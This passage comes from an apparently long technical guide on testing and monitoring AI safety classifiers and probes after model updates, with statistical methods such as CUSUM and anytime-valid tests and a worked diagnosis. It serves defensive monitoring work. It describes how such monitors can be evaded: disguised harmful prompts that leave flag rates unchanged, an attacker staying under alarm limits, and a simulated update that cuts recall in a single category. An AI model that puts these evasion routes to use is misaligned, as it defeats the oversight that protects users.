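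The estimate is inaccurate when the scores do not follow a bell curve. In another experiment, Shire and Kim shifted every score up or down by fixed amounts after an update. The check caught 95.1% of the damaging changes but cleared only 56.8% of the others, and most of its false alarms came from downward shifts. One possible reason is that the real scores included more very high values than a bell curve does, so fewer of them fell below the threshold than the formula predicted. This explanation passed three of the four tests they had registered for it, so it remains unproven. When the estimate suggests that a probe has failed open, a team should confirm it with a direct count on a large set.

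### Checks for any change in the scores

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares two sets of scores without assuming that either follows a bell curve. For every possible score, the team finds the share of old scores and the share of new scores at or below it. The test statistic is the largest difference between the two shares, as *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) explains. The sample sizes determine whether chance could account for that difference.

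With 1,000 prompts before and after the update, a difference of about 0.06 is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Updates A and B in the table both exceed this by the same amount, but A nearly triples the false-positive rate while B hardly changes it. The largest gap usually occurs near the middle of the scores, far from a threshold that flags only the top 1%.

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) treats detecting a shift and assessing its harm as separate problems. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test checks only whether the scores changed.

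*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) describes average thresholded confidence, a method for estimating a classifier's accuracy on new data without labelling it. The method uses old, labelled data to set a confidence threshold so that the share of items above it equals the classifier's accuracy. The share of new items above that threshold is then the estimate of the new accuracy. This estimate is useful only if the same threshold still separates right from wrong verdicts after the change. An update that stretches a probe's scores could break this link by raising the probe's confidence without improving its accuracy.

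A team can also compare the internal states of the old and new models. This needs no labels, but it doesn't account for the probe's direction or threshold. In Shire and Kim's first phase, the similarity score was at least 0.918 at every layer for the Mistral update that raised the false-positive rate most. Even a team that treated only scores above 0.99 as safe would have missed the tripling of the false-positive rate between Llama-3 and Llama-3.1.

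Tsatsos found that the size of the rotation in the direction from safe to unsafe prompts did not predict the change in a probe's accuracy, so measuring the rotation is not enough to check a probe after an update. In the distilled models, 38 directions built from labels unrelated to safety rotated by similar amounts.

*Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (2026) also objects that the similarity between two directions depends partly on sampling noise, because researchers estimate each direction from a limited number of prompts. A reader needs to know what score the noise alone would produce and how many prompts the researchers used. The paper cites a study in which the refusal direction after quantization had a cosine similarity of 0.996 with the original. That study did not report how many prompts the figure was based on, or test how often attacks succeeded against the quantized model.

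### The checks on 156 cells

Shire and Kim compared most of these checks on 156 cells, covering every second layer in the nine update-dataset pairs of their first phase. They called a cell damaged if the probe failed open or closed, as judged by their twofold limit. On average, about 103 cells were damaged and 53 were not.

| Check | What triggers an alarm | Damaged cells caught | Undamaged cells cleared |
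| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AUROC rule | A worse ranking of harmful above harmless prompts | 1.9% | 100% |
| Direct count | A changed number of harmless prompts over the threshold | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Estimated-rate check | A changed mean or spread that matters at the threshold | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | A difference anywhere in the harmless scores | 96.6% | 54.3% |
| Average thresholded confidence | A changed share of scores above a confidence level | 47.9% | over 89.8% |

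The AUROC rule flagged only two cells, because most of the updates moved the scores without changing their order much. The direct count and the estimated-rate check did about equally well. Even the count made mistakes, since many cells were close to the twofold limit and each count used only 1,000 stored prompts.

Average thresholded confidence ranked damaged cells above undamaged ones slightly better than the estimated-rate check did, with an AUROC of 0.965 against 0.952, but it caught fewer than half of the damaged cells because the alarm limit did not suit it. A team could choose a better limit only if it had past updates with known damage to test it on.

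Two-thirds of these cells were damaged, but a company may see many harmless updates for each damaging one. Suppose 20 of 100 updates cause damage and the rates in the table still apply. The estimated-rate check would flag 18 of the 20 damaging updates and raise about 8 false alarms. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test would flag 19 and raise about 37 false alarms, so about two-thirds of the updates it flagged would be harmless.

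The percentages are less certain than they look because layers of the same model tend to move together, so 156 cells provide much less evidence than 156 separate updates would. Shire and Kim also give no confidence intervals for the comparison. The results varied between updates. For the Qwen2.5 update from base model to assistant, the estimated-rate check caught only about one in three damaged cells. For Llama-3 to Llama-3.1, it wrongly flagged two of the three undamaged cells.

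On the nine Mistral fine-tunes, the estimated-rate check again did far better than the AUROC rule. It caught 95.9% of damaged cells and cleared 98.8% of the others, while the AUROC rule caught 4.3% of damaged cells. Almost all of the damage came from safety training, though, and the check caught only 11% of the few damaged cells caused by training on general instructions.

### Losses that harmless prompts cannot reveal

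The checks based on harmless prompts can detect a change in the false-positive rate, but they do not measure recall. In Shire and Kim's second phase, the update from Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 multiplied the false-positive rate by only 1.03, while recall fell from 74.3% to 69.7%. The AUROC fell by 0.004, too little to trigger the AUROC rule either. A company that required at least 70% recall would have needed stored harmful prompts to notice that recall had fallen below that level.

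Overall recall can hide a larger loss in one category. Suppose that after an update, the example company's probe catches 165 of 300 self-harm prompts instead of 202, and nothing else changes. Overall recall is 70.3%, which still meets the requirement, and the false-positive rate is still 1%. Under the bell curves used earlier, the AUROC falls by about 0.005, a tenth of the drop that triggers the AUROC rule. But self-harm recall is now 55%, below the 60% minimum for a category.

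Shire and Kim produced losses in a single category that neither the AUROC rule nor the estimated-rate check flagged. A check devised later, using held-out harmful prompts labelled by category, found them.

Harmless test prompts also need to be split into subgroups. After the update from Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, the probe's false-positive rate on the main test set rose to 1.17 times its old value, but on safe prompts that contain alarming words, the probe raised 2.18 times as many flags as before. A team that checked only the main set would have missed most of these extra false alarms.

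The team should also look at the individual items whose verdict changed. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) compared versions of commercial language models, with 50 runs per item to distinguish real changes from random variation. In six comparisons, the overall score improved while 4.4% to 8.3% of items reliably got worse. The paper tested models rather than safety controls, but at the same rates, a control with 1,000 stored harmful prompts would newly miss 44 to 83 of them while its overall recall rose. If most of those prompts describe the same kind of attack, the update may have made the control easier to bypass with that attack.

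### Deciding which controls to check first

A company with dozens of controls may be unable to repeat every test before every release. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan trained a predictor that ranks probes by how much AUROC they are likely to lose after an update. It uses only information available before anyone tests the probes on the updated model, including the kind of update, the probe's task and layer, its original accuracy, and the distance between harmful and harmless prompts in the original model's internal states.

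Duan compared the predictor with lookup tables, which give the average loss for similar past cases. In each of four tests, the predictor ranked cases of one kind that had been left out of its training data. The scores are Spearman correlations, where 1 means the predicted order matches the real one exactly.

| Left out of training | Best lookup table | Best predictor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One update | 0.632 | 0.724 |
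| One monitoring task | 0.617 | 0.669 |
| One model | 0.643 | 0.669 |
| One family of updates | 0.581 | 0.717 |

Duan set a success margin of 0.05 in advance, and the predictor met it in three of the four tests. It missed the margin in the fourth, which used a model it had not learned from. That test is the most relevant to a company that wants to use the predictor on its own system. Because the study included only two models, the predictor had just one to learn from in that test.

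If a team could recheck only 30% of the probes, choosing them with the predictor would find up to 38 percentage points more of the big drops in AUROC than using a lookup table or choosing at random. Much of the predictor's accuracy came from basic facts about the update and the probe, which alone gave a correlation of 0.669, compared with 0.703 when Duan added all the other measurements. A company without a predictor could therefore begin with fine-tuned models and the tasks with the largest past drops, such as privacy. Duan still recommends quick spot checks after quantization, despite its low failure rate.

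Duan describes the predictor's role as "triage, not certification". The predictor also looks for big drops in AUROC, which is the wrong quantity for a team worried about thresholds. Even a perfect predictor of those drops would have missed all 11 probes that failed open or closed in Shire and Kim's main results, because none of them counted as stale under Duan's criteria.

A company can often avoid this problem for probes by running the direct count on all of them. One pass of the stored harmless prompts through the new model produces the internal states that every probe reads, and scoring those states takes very little computation. The company can then use the ranking only for expensive work, such as labelling new replies or collecting more harmful prompts for a weak category.

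## Watching a control for changes nobody announced

A supplier may change a hosted model without notice, and attackers don't announce new ways to disguise an attack. In these cases no scheduled update prompts a company to test its controls, so it has to monitor them in use. Four signals can help.

| Signal | What it can reveal | What it can miss | Labels needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flag rate and score distribution | Large shifts in scores or traffic | New harm that scores like harmless text | None |
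| Fixed test prompts, run daily | A changed model, classifier or setting | New kinds of traffic | Once, at the start |
| Labelled audits of live traffic | Any harm that the labellers recognise | Rare harm, unless the sample is large | Continuously |
| Estimates of the control's own errors | Traffic on which the control is probably wrong | Harm that the estimator also misjudges | To train the estimator |

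### Why the flag rate can stay still

The example classifier flags 10,730 prompts a day, of which 740 are harmful and 9,990 are harmless. Suppose attackers find a disguise that makes harmful prompts score just like harmless ones, and 500 such prompts a day replace 500 harmless ones. The classifier flags 1% of the disguised prompts, the same share as for harmless ones, so the total is still 10,730. But it now catches only 745 of 1,500 harmful prompts, so recall has fallen from 74% to 50%.

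Comparing the distribution of scores doesn't help either. Even with very unusual scores, the 500 new prompts could move the overall curve by at most 0.05 percentage points, while a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on two days of a million scores each needs a gap of about 0.19 points to reach significance at the 5% level. Ordinary differences between a weekday and a Sunday could easily exceed that, so the test might raise an alarm every weekend and still miss the attack.

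The flag rate can also change when the control has not drifted. In the first section's example of label shift, it rises by about 1,460 prompts a day. The flag rate is easy to track and will reveal a large shift in scores, such as the ones in that section, but a steady rate is not evidence that recall is steady.

### Daily test prompts for a hosted model

Many companies use a model through an API, which lets their software send prompts to a provider's servers. The model's behaviour can change even when its name doesn't. *Provider-Side Safety Drift*, a practitioner's blog post on tianpan.co, explains that a dated model name usually fixes only the weights. The provider can still change the software around the model and the thresholds of its safety filters, often without a release note.

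The post recommends that the company send the model the same set of fifty to a few hundred borderline prompts every day. If the company's own settings also stay the same, a lasting change in the results must come from the provider's side. The company has to send the prompts through the same model name and endpoint (the address its software calls) as its real traffic. tianpan.co describes teams whose tests keep passing because they run against a version that no customer uses.

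The set should include permitted requests that sound dangerous as well as prohibited ones, and the team should count refusals separately for each. Suppose the model refuses 20 of 100 permitted requests and 80 of 100 prohibited ones. If a change moves these figures to 28 and 72, the total is still 100 refusals, even though the model has become worse at handling both kinds of request.

*RADE* (2026) proposes a measure that avoids this cancellation. It is the share of test requests for which the type of outcome, such as an answer or a refusal, differs between two versions of a system. In the example, it would be at least 8%. The measure misses changes in an answer's content when the type of outcome stays the same, so a model that used to answer a medical question safely and now answers it dangerously would count as unchanged.

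The team also has to know how much the results vary when nothing has changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a study in which a model's rate of misaligned answers rises from 0.4% to 0.9%. With 1,000 answers per run, that would be 4 misaligned answers against 9, a difference that chance could easily produce. The paper proposes first measuring the variation between runs of an unchanged model, then testing the method on models with drift of known strength. Its experiments created such drift by fine-tuning models on medical advice and varying the share that was subtly harmful.

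### Detecting a silent change from a few queries

Some researchers look for any change in a hosted model, whether or not it affects safety. This takes far fewer queries than measuring a refusal rate. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent a model the single letter "x" and asked for one token in reply. Some APIs also return the log probabilities of the most likely tokens, which show how strongly the model favoured each one. These values fluctuate slightly even when the model hasn't changed, so the method averages them over ten replies in each of two periods and compares the results.

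In tests on 290 altered versions of five open models, the method distinguished altered models from originals with an AUROC of 0.915 and could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Repeatedly asking questions from an algebra benchmark achieved an AUROC of 0.878. At OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year with the single letter and $332 with the benchmark. However, only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities.

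*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that does not need log probabilities. It looks for prompts on which the two most likely first tokens are almost tied. With the model's randomness setting at its minimum, such a prompt sometimes produces one token and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the weights can break the tie, after which only one token appears.

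A check sends five of these prompts three times each and compares the replies with 50 stored replies per prompt. It detected altered versions of nine open models with an AUROC of 0.90. At the same cost, the best competing method that used only the replies reached 0.61. The search found at least one tied prompt on 73% to 78% of 131 hosted endpoints.

A single check can be unreliable even with an AUROC of 0.90. If two tokens are tied, three samples will all be the same token a quarter of the time, and a strict comparison on that prompt would wrongly report a change. All five prompts would report a false change in about one check in a thousand. A missed change is much less likely if the new model always picks one token, because the 50 stored replies almost certainly include both.

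Both methods found apparent changes in commercial services:

| Method | Endpoints | Period | Suspected changes | Confirmation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Log probabilities | 189 | Over four months | 37 | None |
| Tied prompts | 53 | 23 days | 8 | One matched a provider's public changelog |

To limit false alarms, the team that used tied prompts counted only changes that lasted at least four days. In the confirmed case, the provider Together AI had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model. Chauvin and his co-authors asked some of the providers in the log-probability study about earlier suspected changes. Two declined to give details and two did not reply. The number of real changes among the 37 is therefore unknown, as is the number the method missed.

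Other methods suit particular kinds of change. *You've Changed* (2025) applies the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to larger samples of a model's text and can also detect some hidden instructions an attacker has added to the prompt. *SLICE* (2026) is designed for cases where a provider sends only some requests to a cheaper model. It uses prompts on which the two models almost never give the same reply, so a single reply is strong evidence of which model answered. The auditor has to know both candidate models and sample them beforehand, and the experiment used 28,000 replies from each model to each prompt.

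None of these methods shows whether a change is harmful. *Ventor-QTest* (2026), an audit of hosted models, found little association between its measures of change and accuracy on a set of difficult science questions, although very large deviations did coincide with worse results on long command-line tasks. An alarm from 15 queries is a reason for a safety team to run the full set of test prompts and re-score the control's reference set.

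### Adding up small changes with CUSUM

A company that checks a model every hour, with a 1% false alarm rate, will get about 88 false alarms a year. Requiring a larger change before raising an alarm reduces that number but makes small changes harder to detect. Adding up evidence over time works better, because random variation tends to cancel out while a lasting shift accumulates.

E. S. Page published the best-known rule of this kind, the cumulative sum or CUSUM, in 1954. Chauvin and colleagues name it as an option that they had not explored for log probabilities. The rule keeps one running sum:

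*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − *m* − *k*)

Here *x*ₜ is today's measurement, *m* is its normal average and *k* is the allowance. The sum starts at zero and grows only when a measurement exceeds the average by more than the allowance. It never falls below zero, so a long quiet period can't push it so low that it hides a later change. The team raises an alarm when the sum exceeds the alarm limit, *h*.

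Suppose the example company sends 200 prohibited requests to a hosted model each day. The model normally answers 40 of them, with a standard deviation of 4 from day to day. The company wants to detect a rise to 44. The allowance, *k*, is usually half the shift to be detected, so here it is 2, and the sum grows by the number of answers above 42. The company sets the alarm limit at 20, or five standard deviations.

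On the first five days the model answers 39, 43, 41, 36 and 42 requests, and the sum never exceeds 1. Overnight, the provider loosens a filter:

| Day | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Requests answered | 45 | 43 | 48 | 41 | 46 | 44 | 47 | 42 | 49 |
| Difference from 42 | +3 | +1 | +6 | −1 | +4 | +2 | +5 | 0 | +7 |
| Running sum | 3 | 4 | 10 | 9 | 13 | 15 | 20 | 20 | 27 |

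The alarm comes on day 14, the ninth day after the change. A rule that triggers only when a single day's count is more than three standard deviations above normal (above 52) would not have triggered by then.

Raising the alarm limit reduces false alarms but delays the detection of real changes. The table gives averages from a standard approximation that assumes independent, normally distributed measurements and an allowance of half a standard deviation. Shifts are also in standard deviations, so the rise from 40 to 44 is a shift of 1.

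| Alarm limit | Days between false alarms | Delay for a shift of 0.5 | Delay for a shift of 1 | Delay for a shift of 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | about 120 | 17 days | 6 days | 3 days |
| 4 | about 340 | 27 days | 8 days | 3 days |
| 5 | about 940 | 38 days | 10 days | 4 days |

For comparison, the three-standard-deviation rule would raise a false alarm about every 740 days and take 44 days on average to detect a shift of one standard deviation. CUSUM raises fewer false alarms and detects small, lasting changes sooner. A simple limit on each day's result works just as well for a sudden collapse.

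The rule above only detects a rise. To detect a fall too, the team keeps a second sum with the signs reversed, which roughly halves the time between false alarms. An inaccurate average is a larger problem. If the company estimates *m* from 30 days of data, the estimate is typically off by about 0.18 standard deviations. When the true average is higher than the estimate by that much, the time between false alarms for the original one-sum rule falls from 940 days to about 230.

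### Testing repeatedly without multiplying false alarms

A team might instead run an ordinary significance test every day. At the 5% level, each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. Over 30 days of separate samples, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. Pooling all the data so far and testing the growing sample each day lowers this chance, but it is still about 19% after ten tests and 25% after twenty, and it keeps rising as long as the team keeps testing.

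A control's scores may be accurate on average and still cause this problem. *E-valuator* (2025) studied systems that repeatedly score an agent's work and stop runs that seem likely to fail. It explains that adjusting the scores to match the true success rate does not control how often such a system stops a run that would have succeeded.

An anytime-valid test limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, no matter how often the team checks the results. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) applied this approach to deployed models in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*. They argued that a monitor should ignore harmless shifts and raise an alarm only if the model's errors increase significantly. Prinster and colleagues published another monitor, WATCH, in 2025. Sandoval and Topcu describe it as raising anytime-valid alarms and adapting to benign shifts.

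One way to build such a test is to multiply likelihood ratios. For each labelled item, the team divides the probability of the result under a worrying error rate by its probability under the normal rate. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) uses this factor for each event:

harmful item: *r* / *p*₀

harmless item: (1 − *r*) / (1 − *p*₀)

Here *p*₀ is the highest rate the team considers normal and *r* is the worrying rate. As long as the true rate stays at or below *p*₀, the product doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. This is also the limit on the total chance of a false alarm if the team raises an alarm at 20. The events don't have to be independent. The paper averages the product over many values of *r*, because the team rarely knows in advance how bad a change will be.

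### Labelled audits of live traffic

An audit of passed traffic can reveal the disguised attack that left the flag rate unchanged. Before the attack, 260 of the 989,270 prompts passed each day are harmful. Once it begins, 755 are. If the company labels a random 5,000 passed prompts a day, it will find about 1.3 harmful ones a day before the attack and 3.8 during it. Each harmful prompt multiplies the evidence of a change by 2.9, while each day's harmless prompts together multiply it by 0.08. Two days with four harmful prompts each would raise the evidence from 1 to about 34 and trigger an alarm.

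This quick result assumes that the attack begins on the same day as the test. The product shrinks on normal days, so after 30 of them the test would need about 23 days to detect the same attack. Starting a new test each month limits this delay, but each new test adds another 5% chance of a false alarm. CUSUM avoids the delay because its sum never falls below zero, though it will raise a false alarm if it runs long enough.

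Tests based on a running average have the same weakness. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) compares a model's average error since monitoring began with its error under normal conditions. Suppose the error rate stays at its normal 1% for 90 days and then jumps to 3%. If the tolerance is half a percentage point, the running average takes another 30 days to reach the 1.5% limit.

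Sampling mostly from prompts that score just below the threshold would require fewer labels but work badly for this attack, because only about 41 of the 500 disguised prompts fall within one standard deviation below the threshold. Below that range, the number of harmful prompts rises from 50 to about 500.

A patient attacker can also cause some harm while staying below the alarm limit. *Limits of Statistical Assurance* proves a bound on how many excess harmful events can occur before its test raises an alarm. The bound grows roughly with the square root of the planned number of events.

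### Estimating the control's own errors

A monitor can avoid daily labels by estimating how often the control is wrong. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) extends the approach of Podkopaev and Ramdas with a trained model that estimates the control's errors. The monitor raises an alarm if large estimated errors become significantly more common.

Sandoval and Topcu apply the idea to safety classifiers. They train two probes on a classifier's internal states, using items labelled under the company's policy. One probe estimates how likely a "safe" verdict is to be correct, and the other does the same for "unsafe" verdicts. Because the estimates are separate, an alarm also shows which way the control has probably drifted.

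For each kind of verdict, the monitor counts how many items have an estimated chance of being correct below 50%, and how many have one below 95%. Each count feeds a running sum that works like CUSUM but adds log-likelihood ratios. The 95% count provides most of the sensitivity because it includes verdicts that are probably correct but have become less certain.

Sandoval and Topcu estimated the normal rates from 2,000 clean items and allowed for the error in those estimates. They then set the alarm limits by replaying clean traffic in 4,000 simulated streams of 19,000 items, aiming for at most a 30% chance of a false alarm per stream.

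In their main test, the monitor watched Llama-Guard-3, an open safety classifier from Meta, on recorded traffic from a public dataset. They simulated attack campaigns with ten categories of harm that the probes had not learned, and ran each category ten times. The share of campaign items rose steadily from 0% to 30% across 19,000 items. They ran the same streams through a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the classifier's ordinary scores and average thresholded confidence, the method described in the previous section.

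| Monitor | Campaigns detected | Median attack rate at first alarm | Campaign items received by then | False alarms in 90 clean runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Error estimates | 100 of 100 | 11.5% | about 420 | 14 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on scores | 100 of 100 | 13.4% | about 570 | 0 |
| Average thresholded confidence | – | – | – | 90 |

The fourth column is calculated from the attack rates and includes some harmless items because the campaigns were mixed. Average thresholded confidence raised an alarm on every clean run, so Sandoval and Topcu did not report its detections. The monitor was useless because the share of low-confidence items was slightly higher in the clean test traffic (7.3%) than in the traffic that set its limit (6.1%).

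The plain score test looks like the better choice for many companies. It needs neither labelled training data nor access to internal states, and it raised no false alarms. The error estimates raised the alarm about 150 campaign items earlier, but they would give a company with 19,000 items a month roughly two false alarms a year, each triggering an audit of at least 300 labels. The earlier warning may justify those audits if the campaign concerns weapons, but probably not if it concerns insults. At the example company's million prompts a day, the same false-alarm rate would mean about eight false alarms daily. The company would have to calibrate the monitor for much longer streams, which would delay its alarms.

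The score test may raise more false alarms in practice than it did on the clean runs, which contained no drift at all. Real traffic changes in many harmless ways, and in Shire and Kim's experiments the same kind of test raised an alarm after nearly half of the harmless updates. Error estimates should in principle be unaffected by a harmless shift, but this comparison did not test that. The 90 clean runs were also reshuffled versions of a single stream, so the false-alarm rates are less certain than they would be with 90 independent runs.

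All the alarms in the ten campaigns came from "safe" verdicts, as expected when a classifier misses harm. Sandoval and Topcu also built two campaigns of harmless items that the classifier wrongly blocked. The monitor detected these in all 20 runs, at a median rate of 5.7%, and every first alarm came from "unsafe" verdicts.

An attack rate of 11.5% is very high. The 500 disguised prompts in the example are only 0.05% of traffic, or 1/230 of that rate, and nothing in the experiment suggests the monitor would detect them. The probes could also misclassify a new kind of harm with high confidence. Sandoval and Topcu acknowledge that their estimates are reliable only while the probes match current traffic, and drift can break that match.

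The monitor can also miss later campaigns in a series. In five longer experiments, Sandoval and Topcu ran a series of campaigns against the same system. After each successful repair, they added the latest campaign to the traffic that the monitor treated as normal. Two of the series ended with a campaign that raised no alarm. One was a material harm campaign that came fourth, and the other was a fraud campaign that came fifth. The monitor had detected both categories in every run when they came first. By the time it missed them, attacks made up 43% and 54% of its "normal" traffic, respectively, so the new campaign no longer changed the counts enough to raise an alarm.

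Without an alarm there was no audit, so nobody could tell whether those campaigns were harmless. A company can reduce this risk by auditing a small random sample on a fixed schedule, whatever the monitor shows. It should also keep comparing the control with its fixed requirement, not only with the updated reference.

### Watching harmful subgroups

A change confined to one kind of harm can go unnoticed in statistics about all traffic. Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *DriftGuard* for separate monitors on the groups of content where a miss would matter most. Their system raises an alarm if any monitor exceeds its own limit.

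They tested it on a small classifier of toxic comments in two settings. In the first, the classifier learned from earlier comments in Civil Comments, a public dataset, and judged 6,500 comments from 2017. In the second, it learned from Jigsaw, a different dataset, and judged 3,000 DynaHate examples, which people had written to fool hate-speech classifiers. An asterisk in the table marks an alarm.

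| What the monitor measures | Civil Comments | DynaHate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Difference in overall text (limit 0.30) | 0.078 | 0.280 |
| Share of comments attacking an identity group | +3.3 points* | – |
| Average score for identity attacks | +0.031* | – |
| Classifier's uncertainty | +0.007 | +0.219* |
| Average estimated probability of toxicity | −0.001 | +0.141* |
| Share of comments flagged | −0.1 points | +16.5 points* |
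| Toxic comments missed, as a share of all comments | +1.2 points* | +13.1 points* |

In the Civil Comments result, the flag rate hid a loss. The classifier flagged slightly fewer comments than before but missed more toxic ones, and its uncertainty hardly changed. Attacks on identity groups had become more common, which the measure of overall text did not detect. On DynaHate, the classifier flagged far more comments but also missed far more, so a rising flag rate does not prove that protection has improved.

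These results support watching subgroups, but they depend on information that a live system may not have. The missed-toxicity monitor used the true labels, and the identity monitors used annotations that DynaHate lacks. Xin and colleagues suggest that a live system could use delayed reviews, disagreement between models or lists of high-risk words instead, but did not test these substitutes. About half of the comments in the Civil Comments sample were toxic, far more than in most real traffic.

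Whether a monitor raises an alarm also depends on its limit. A limit below 0.078 on overall text would have raised an alarm in both settings. Xin and colleagues describe their limits as operating points for the experiment and report no false-alarm rate. Their limit on missed toxic comments was an increase of 0.5 points. If both batches contained 6,500 comments and the classifier normally missed toxic comments amounting to 7% of the total, chance alone would push the increase past that limit in about one comparison in eight. Chance is unlikely to explain the observed rise of 1.2 points, but the system has several monitors, and each adds its own false alarms.

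After an alarm, the system retrains the classifier on 800 examples, chosen mainly from the toxic comments the classifier is likely to miss and the harmless ones it is likely to flag. Recall rose from 84.5% to 87.8% on Civil Comments and from 71.1% to 85.2% on DynaHate. Retraining on 800 random examples, balanced between toxic and harmless, raised recall to 85.0% and 81.7%, respectively.

The comparison between the two ways of choosing examples has a flaw. Xin and colleagues report that random selection had lower recall in both settings, yet missed fewer toxic comments as a share of all comments. That is impossible if both versions judged the same comments. On Civil Comments, the published figures imply that 50% of the comments were toxic in one evaluation and 33% in the other. The retrained classifier probably improved on the original, since the figures for those two are consistent with each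 other, but the advantage over random selection is uncertain.

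## Finding the cause and limiting harm in the meantime

After an alarm, a company should establish whether the measurement is sound, which way the control has moved, which harm categories are affected, when the change began and what the control has let through since then. It can start limiting harm as soon as it knows the direction and the categories, even if it has not found the cause.

Suppose the example company rushes out a security fix that replaces assistant model 8.1 with 8.2 without running the usual tests. On the same day, an engineer raises the probe's threshold from 2.326 to 2.40 to reduce false alarms. The share of prompts the probe flags falls from 1.07% to 0.30%, and a week later the monitoring system raises an alarm.

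### From the alarm to the start date

A gap in the logs could produce the same drop, so the team first checks that the logs cover all traffic and that the probe still runs on every input route. It then confirms that the stored prompts and labels in the reference set have not changed, and re-scores the set. The re-scoring should use the hardware recorded in the baseline.

A drop in harmful prompts could not explain this alarm, because the probe normally catches only 740 of them a day and the number of flags has fallen by almost 7,800. On the reference set, the probe now catches 559 of 1,000 harmful prompts and flags 12 of 5,000 harmless ones, so it has failed open.

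Recall has fallen in every category, from 82% to 66% for weapons, from 74% to 56% for fraud and from 67% to 48% for self-harm. This suggests a cause that affects all prompts. A loss in only one category could be either an accident of training or sabotage. Shire and Kim produced their undetected single-category losses by simulating an attacker who controls a model update. In one of the three categories they targeted, the attack succeeded in three of five attempts, cutting recall by at least ten percentage points.

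The daily flag rate dropped on the day of the release, which shows when the change happened. For a slower change, the team can estimate the last normal day as the last day on which a CUSUM monitor's running sum was zero. In the earlier example of a hosted model, the alarm came on day 14, but the sum was last zero on day 5, the day before the provider's change took effect.

### The swap test

The model and the threshold changed on the same day, so the team cannot separate their effects by date. It runs a swap test, scoring the same items with every combination of the old and new model and threshold. The items are the reference set and 400 harmful prompts that reviewers recently found in live traffic.

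| Model | Threshold | Stored harmful prompts caught, of 1,000 | Stored harmless prompts flagged, of 5,000 | Recall on recent harmful prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old | Old | 740 | 50 | 73% |
| Old | New | 715 | 41 | 71% |
| New | Old | 588 | 15 | 58% |
| New | New | 559 | 12 | 55% |

The model update caused most of the loss. Restoring the old threshold alone would raise recall only to 59%, while restoring the old model alone would raise it to 71.5%, just above the 70% minimum. Recall is almost the same on recent and stored prompts in every row, so there is no sign that a change in traffic contributed.

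Each change's effect depends slightly on the order of the changes. The model update reduces catches by 152 at the old threshold and by 156 at the new one. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) uses Shapley values, which average the effect of each change over every possible order. On average, the model update reduces catches by 154 and the threshold change reduces them by 27, which add up to the total loss of 181. The paper's method estimates the effects of changes in data, whereas the company can switch each component directly.

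Each additional change doubles the number of combinations to test, but leaving a change out can make the result ambiguous. Three of Shire and Kim's updates changed both the model's weights and its prompt format. Afterwards, the probes flagged between 2.4 and 10.4 times as many safe prompts containing alarming words, and Shire and Kim could not tell how much of the rise came from the weights. A team can separate the two effects by running the new weights with the old prompt format and the old weights with the new format.

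Duan made a similar comparison in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* and found that the probes failed in almost the same cases whether a fine-tuned adapter was kept separate or merged into the model. Duan therefore attributes the drops in AUROC to the new weights rather than to how the software served them.

If recall is unchanged on the stored prompts but has dropped on recent ones, the traffic has probably changed. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) divides such a drop into three parts: more cases that are hard but familiar, a changed relationship between inputs and correct answers, and cases that were rare or absent in training. For a safety classifier, these might be a rise in subtle fraud requests, an innocent word that becomes code for a drug, and a new disguise for harmful prompts. The paper tests the method on census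 records and satellite images, so its accuracy on prompts is unknown.

### Changes that cancel out

A swap test that reports only total recall can miss a serious loss. Suppose instead that the company had released a new model together with a retrained probe, with these results on the stored harmful prompts:

| Model | Probe | Weapons, of 250 | Fraud, of 450 | Self-harm, of 300 | Total, of 1,000 |
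| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old | Old | 205 | 333 | 202 | 740 |
| Old | New | 205 | 393 | 202 | 800 |
| New | Old | 205 | 333 | 142 | 680 |
| New | New | 205 | 393 | 142 | 740 |

Total recall is the same before and after the release, but the new model has cut self-harm recall from 67% to 47%, well below the 60% minimum for a category. The new probe has improved fraud recall enough to offset this loss in the total. The table also shows that the company should keep the new probe if it goes back to the old model.

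### When the old version is gone

If a supplier has withdrawn the old model, the team can still fill in some of the table. The baseline includes the old model's score for every stored prompt, so the team can apply any threshold to them. The team cannot test a retrained probe on the old model unless it also saved the model's internal states.

Saving the old model's activations at approval takes little storage. For the 11,000 prompts in the example baseline, one averaged list of 4,096 numbers per prompt takes about 180 megabytes for one layer, or about 6 gigabytes for all 32 layers of a model such as Llama-3.1-8B. For a control that reads replies, the company can save the old model's replies.

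Once the old model is withdrawn, the company can't roll back to it, and saved data can't show how it would have handled prompts that arrived later. If attackers changed their methods in the same week, the company may never learn how much of the loss on recent traffic came from the update.

### Interim measures

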